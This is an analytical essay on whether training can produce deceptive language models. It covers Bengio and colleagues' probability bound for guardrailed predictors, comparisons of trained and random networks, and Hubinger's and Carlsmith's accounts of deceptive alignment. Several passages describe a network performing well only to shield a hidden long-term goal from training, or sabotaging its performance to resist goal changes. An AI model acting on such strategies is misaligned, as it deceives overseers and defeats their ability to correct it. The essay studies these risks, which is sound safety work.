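The second argument starts from a particular harmful event, such as the system escaping human control. Before each answer is released, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of this event, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail, releasing its answers raises the log-odds of the event by more than a set threshold, compared with releasing none. This increase is calculated from the posterior, so a dangerous predictor usually underestimates harm. A simple bias towards low estimates could have the same effect, so the predictor need not have an aim.

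The bound compares predictors within a loss band, the set of all predictors whose loss lies within one narrow interval:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous at step }t)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. C_bad limits the factor by which training raises that share in any band at any step.

The proof is short. Let w_B be the probability that a run is in band B at step t, and let d_t(B) be the share of dangerous predictors among the runs in that band. Then

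$$\sum_B w_B\,d_t(B)\;\le\;\sum_B w_B\,C_{\text{bad}}\,d_0(B)\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}\sum_B w_B\;=\;C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

The first inequality follows from the definition of C_bad, the second follows from the definition of R_shell, and the probabilities w_B add up to 1. The proof uses no property of gradient descent or log loss, so the bound is reassuring only to the extent that its two factors are small.

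Path dependence affects the bound through C_bad. If one in a million random predictors in a band is dangerous, and training raises this share to one in a hundred, C_bad is at least 10,000. The bound is then at least 1%, even though dangerous predictors are rare among random ones. The bound can overstate the risk, because the largest share and the largest increase may come from different bands.

Lock-in alone does not raise C_bad. Suppose every run forms one of 100 circuits by chance and keeps it to the end. If dangerous predictors are equally common among networks with each circuit, which circuit a run keeps does not affect safety. Suppose instead that only 1% of the random networks in a band contain a certain circuit, but all the dangerous ones do. If training always forms this circuit, never removes it and changes nothing else, the dangerous share rises from one in a million to one in 10,000,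 so C_bad is 100.

More generally, if training locks in a structure that a fraction f of random networks with the same loss contain, the dangerous share can rise by a factor of at most 1/f. A 10,000-fold rise therefore requires a structure found in at most one in 10,000 of those networks. Training may well produce structures that rare, but they raise the dangerous share only if they are more common among dangerous networks than among the others.

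C_bad can also be large without any path dependence. If every run ended at the same dangerous predictor, whatever its seed and data order, the dangerous share would be 100%.

### Why the two factors might be small

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be small because serious harm would require many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each of 100 users. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. If a single bias caused all the errors, the probability of making them all would be 1%.

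In an appendix, they treat a predictor's errors as a direction in a space of d dimensions, roughly one for each possible question. Suppose that m of these dimensions matter for the harm and that all directions are equally likely. On average, the harmful dimensions then contain a share m/d of the squared error. The probability that they contain at least some larger share v is at most

$$\exp\!\Big[-\tfrac d2\,D(v\,\|\,m/d)\Big],\qquad D(a\|b)=a\ln\tfrac ab+(1-a)\ln\tfrac{1-a}{1-b}$$

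If 10,000 of a million dimensions are harmful, the average harmful share is 1%. If danger requires a share of at least 2%, the probability of danger is at most about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰. With ten harmful dimensions out of 1,000, the same formula gives a much weaker limit of at most about 14%.

The estimate therefore depends on how many kinds of error can vary independently. A network answers all questions with the same weights, and sometimes with the same few components. In some of the models Gupta and colleagues tested, for example, eight attention heads were behind most of the deference to hints. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if harmful errors coincide with changes that barely raise the loss.

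They expect C_bad to be small because no training signal points towards danger. Dangerous predictors can become more common within a band only if danger happens to correlate with something that affects training, such as the gradients, the remaining errors, the curvature of the loss or the state of the optimiser. An early circuit could create such a correlation because it changes the gradients that later circuits receive.

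Bengio and colleagues also require training to be symmetric between futures that the prior does not distinguish. Training must treat a predictor that favours one such future exactly like a mirror-image predictor that favours the other. This rules out a systematic push towards either future, but a single run can still end up favouring one. Similarly, over many random starts, the toy network with loss (ab − 1)² ends with two positive weights as often as with two negative ones, but each run ends with one or the other. They accept that a predictor can break the symmetry through lopsided errors.

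The symmetry still gives some protection when a harm has many equally likely alternatives. If a run can favour only one of 1,000 such outcomes, and the initial weights favour none of them, each has a probability of at most 0.1%. The protection is weaker for a harm such as escaping human control, which could serve many different aims.

Gradient descent corrects rare errors slowly, so another requirement is that a minimum share of the training questions concern harm. Suppose that this share is 1% and that, on one in 1,000 of these questions, the predictor gives harm a probability of 0.01 where the posterior gives 0.5. Each such answer adds 1.61 nats of log loss, and together these answers raise the average loss over all training questions by 0.000016 nats. This penalty is weak, but ordinary web text might contain no comparable questions.

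Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the argument by sampling many random initialisations and training runs, then searching narrow loss bands for dangerous predictors. Finding many would count against a small R_shell. Finding none would not establish that R_shell is small, because even if 300 independent runs all turned out safe, the probability that a run produces a dangerous predictor could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence. Few laboratories could afford 300 large pretraining runs.

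They also suggest checking whether gradients, curvature or optimiser state predict some measurable stand-in for danger among predictors with equal loss. If so, C_bad is probably large. Researchers could run the same check with circuits found at early checkpoints, which would test more directly whether early structure makes a model dangerous.

### Trained networks and random networks

To tell which factor is large, researchers need to compare trained networks with random ones that have the same loss; finding dangerous trained networks would not be enough. Almost no random network predicts text well, so nobody can make this comparison for a language model by drawing weights at random, but several groups have tried it with small classifiers.

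In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 handwritten digits, labelled odd or even, in up to a million separate runs. They stopped each run when the network classified all the training digits correctly, then recorded its answers on 100 new digits. They also estimated how often random networks that fit the training digits would give each pattern of answers, using a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that exactly describes random networks with infinitely wide layers.

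Of the roughly 10³⁰ possible patterns of answers, the same few tens accounted for 90% of the trained networks and 90% of the random ones. A pattern's probability typically differed by less than a factor of ten between the two groups. The trained networks got 1.88% of the new digits wrong and the random ones 1.61%. Mingard and colleagues found similar though sometimes looser agreement on pictures of clothes, film reviews and a small dataset about the ionosphere, and with several optimisers. The optimiser and batch size made small differences.

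For common patterns, training changed the probabilities only modestly. But the safety bound depends on rare patterns, and 2.3% of the trained networks produced patterns that did not occur in a million random samples. Many of these may have been too rare to appear in both groups, but they could include a class of patterns produced by one in a million random networks and one in a hundred trained ones. The 100 test digits also came from the same source as the training digits, so the agreement between random and trained networks may not extend to unfamiliar inputs, where a hidden aim could act without having raised the training loss.

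Other researchers use "guess and check", drawing random weights until a network fits the training data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) estimated how common such networks are from the number of draws needed, and compared the randomly drawn networks with networks trained by SGD. The method works only for very small training sets. If each random network chose between two labels for each example by coin toss, fitting 20 examples would take about a million draws, and fitting 40 would take about a trillion.

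*Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that Chiang and colleagues found that random networks generalise well if they fit their training data. It attributes this to the architecture, because most settings of the weights compute simple functions. Bad solutions with low loss also exist, but random sampling is unlikely to find them.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, note that earlier experiments disagree. In some, random sampling generalised poorly, while others suggested that good solutions occupy most of the low-loss region. The two groups of experiments had used training sets of different sizes, and Pakman and colleagues studied sizes in between. They used binary networks and a method from physics that estimates how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally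 shrank as the training set grew.

If this trend continued to the scale of pretraining, trained language models might resemble random networks with the same loss fairly closely, which would favour a small C_bad. But that is a long extrapolation from small classifiers, and average accuracy is weak evidence about solutions that make up one network in a million.

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) measure the size of the region around a language model's weights in which behaviour stays similar. They use this to estimate the probability of drawing such a network at random, and find that the probability falls during training. If two models had equal loss but different early training, this method could show which kind of solution is rarer among random networks, but not how often training produces each kind.

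### How an early aim might lock in

These comparisons do not explain how a network would acquire an aim. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger described how training might produce a deceptive model, both when path dependence is high and when it is low.

With high path dependence, a network first learns rough proxies for what training rewards. In a game where the coin is always at the right-hand edge, for example, it learns to go right. Meanwhile, it learns more about the world, eventually including the training process itself. By then it has learned more about what earns reward than its proxies reflect.

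Gradient descent could improve the proxies one by one, but Hubinger argues that turning a proxy into a long-term goal is a shorter route to better performance. A network with the goal of collecting coins forever has a reason to do whatever training rewards, because doing so keeps training from changing the goal before the network can act on it. The network therefore uses everything it knows to perform well, and its performance improves. From then on, a goal of collecting stamps would produce the same performance, so gradient descent keeps whichever goal happened to form early in training.

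If path dependence is low, the outcome depends on how simple each possible network is and how much computation it needs. Hubinger assumes that the candidates have the same knowledge and planning ability and differ only in their goals. A network that shares the designers' goal has to store that goal in full, while a deceptive one can store any simple long-term goal and work out what the designers want. Deceptive networks need more computation, but they are simpler and there are more of them.

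Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because of the work of Mingard and colleagues. But their experiments compared large groups of networks that started from different random weights. An early accident could still have fixed the outcome of each run, as long as such accidents produced each pattern about as often as random sampling does.

Hubinger expected that training which rewards a complex goal would produce deception whether path dependence is high or low. The goal in pretraining, predicting text, is much simpler, and gradient descent might install it directly. He therefore guessed that pretraining alone would not make language models deceptive, though he was not very confident.

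Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, considers a variant in which the long-term goal forms for reasons unrelated to deception, then gives the network a reason to cooperate with training once it understands that it is being trained. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, but thinks the assumption that such an ambitious goal would form at all is one of the weaker parts of the story. Training might remove the goal before the network understands its situation. Even after the network becomes deceptive, training might gradually turn it into another type that performs slightly better.

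He also objects to Hubinger's shortcut. Gradient descent makes small changes, and each has to improve performance. Removing a goal's time limit all at once might help, but it is unclear whether extending the goal slightly further into the future would help at all.

Carlsmith, in *Aiming at reward-on-the-episode as part of a power-motivated instrumental strategy*, also doubts that the goal would stay fixed. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years for money to donate, while a machine keeps adjusting the altruist's brain to improve the stacking. The altruist might well end up caring about bricks, because values and skills are not neatly separated in a brain, and they may not be in a network either. If many long-term goals lead to equally good performance, training doesn't favor the original one, so a goal about paperclips could drift into one about staples.

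A network might try to stop training from changing its goal by making its performance collapse whenever the goal changed. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any model that is not wildly superhuman.

Hubinger and Carlsmith draw different conclusions from the same absence of a gradient on a goal. Without that gradient, the goal stays fixed only if weight decay and updates made for other reasons don't change it either. Even if the goal drifts, the network would not necessarily be safe, since it could end up with a different long-term goal that still motivates deception.

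### Which steps could happen under log loss

Training on log loss also produces proxies, such as matching a verb to the nearest noun. But this proxy is a rule for predicting text, not a preference for any outcome in the world.

A predictor also learns about training, because its text includes papers about machine learning. Carlsmith suggests that a capable pretrained model could be close to understanding its own situation, even if it has not learned that the descriptions of training apply to itself. Knowing that they do is of little use for predicting text that people wrote for other people. Hubinger expected this knowledge to become useful eventually, for example in answering questions about machine learning, but was unsure when.

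A long-term goal depends much more on reward. Suppose that a model generates a whole text y and receives a reward R(y), which depends on the text. The gradient of its expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim q_\theta}[R(y)]=\mathbb E_{y\sim q_\theta}\Big[R(y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln q_\theta(y_t|y_{<t})\Big]$$

The reward for the complete text multiplies the term for every token, so training can reinforce an early token because of what it led to later. In pretraining, the gradient of the loss on a text x from the corpus is

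$$-\sum_t\nabla_\theta\ln q_\theta(x_t|x_{<t})$$

The model's predictions do not affect the tokens in x. Even after a wrong prediction, the next context contains the real token. Pretraining on a fixed corpus therefore cannot reinforce a prediction for its effects on later text, let alone on the world.

Hubinger's shortcut also loses much of its advantage. Under log loss, the correct token provides a gradient for every active component that could have helped predict it, so gradient descent can connect unused knowledge directly to the output. A network that predicts well to protect an aim has to compute the same prediction and also its reason for giving it.

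The extra computation for a hidden aim uses capacity that could have improved other predictions. If the loss is proportional to the number of weights raised to the power −0.1, a plausible exponent, using 0.1% of the weights for the aim would raise a loss of 2 nats by about 0.0002 nats. This increase is very small, but unlike the loss from a rare error, it would occur on ordinary text in every batch.

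Lock-in doesn't require reward. An aim that never changes a prediction on the training data gets no gradient from log loss, whether it formed early or late in training. Log loss could therefore leave such an aim in place, even if it is unlikely to create one.

### What would support or erode an aim

Weight decay and unrelated updates gradually weaken a structure that the gradient doesn't maintain, so an aim that forms early but doesn't improve prediction would probably fade by the end of pretraining.

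An aim could escape this if it used machinery that helps prediction. A model can better predict what a chess player or a swindler will write next if it represents what that person wants and works out how they might get it. Log loss supports such machinery throughout training, and parts of it, such as the persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found, form early.

Normally, the goal this machinery pursues has to come from the context, since different characters want different things. Training would have to fix one goal across contexts to give the network an aim of its own, which might take few additional weights. But a fixed goal would worsen predictions about everyone who does not share it. If it halved the probability of the right token once in 1,000 tokens, it would add 0.0007 nats to the average loss, more than 40 times as much as the rare errors about harm in the earlier example.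 Training on log loss would remove such an aim from ordinary contexts, but not from contexts that are extremely rare or absent from the data.

Path dependence is most likely to matter in those unfamiliar contexts. When a prompt gives few clues about who is writing, the model still has to continue it in some character's voice. If the prompt is also unlike anything in the corpus, log loss does not determine which character the model uses, so the seed or the order of the data could. The evidence on dispositions, such as Huang and Cai's unstable item maps, does not suggest that pretraining fixes a default character early.

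Bengio worries that ordinary pretraining can give a model aims imitated from people, a concern that does not depend on lock-in. He told 80,000 Hours that AI systems have disobeyed instructions in order to keep other AI systems from being shut down. He finds this hard to explain as a result of reward but easy to explain as imitation of people, who protect others like themselves. A perfect predictor of human text would also produce deception when continuing a story about a deceptive character. Reaching the minimum of log loss would not remove such imitated aims, so his design tries to separate what people say from what is true.

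After pretraining, most language models undergo reward training, which can supply the steps that log loss does not. By then a model knows a great deal about training and can model agents. Carlsmith points out that this may leave developers little time to shape its goals before it understands its situation. A model that remains a pure predictor gets no reward training, so an aim that motivates deception would have to come from pretraining alone.
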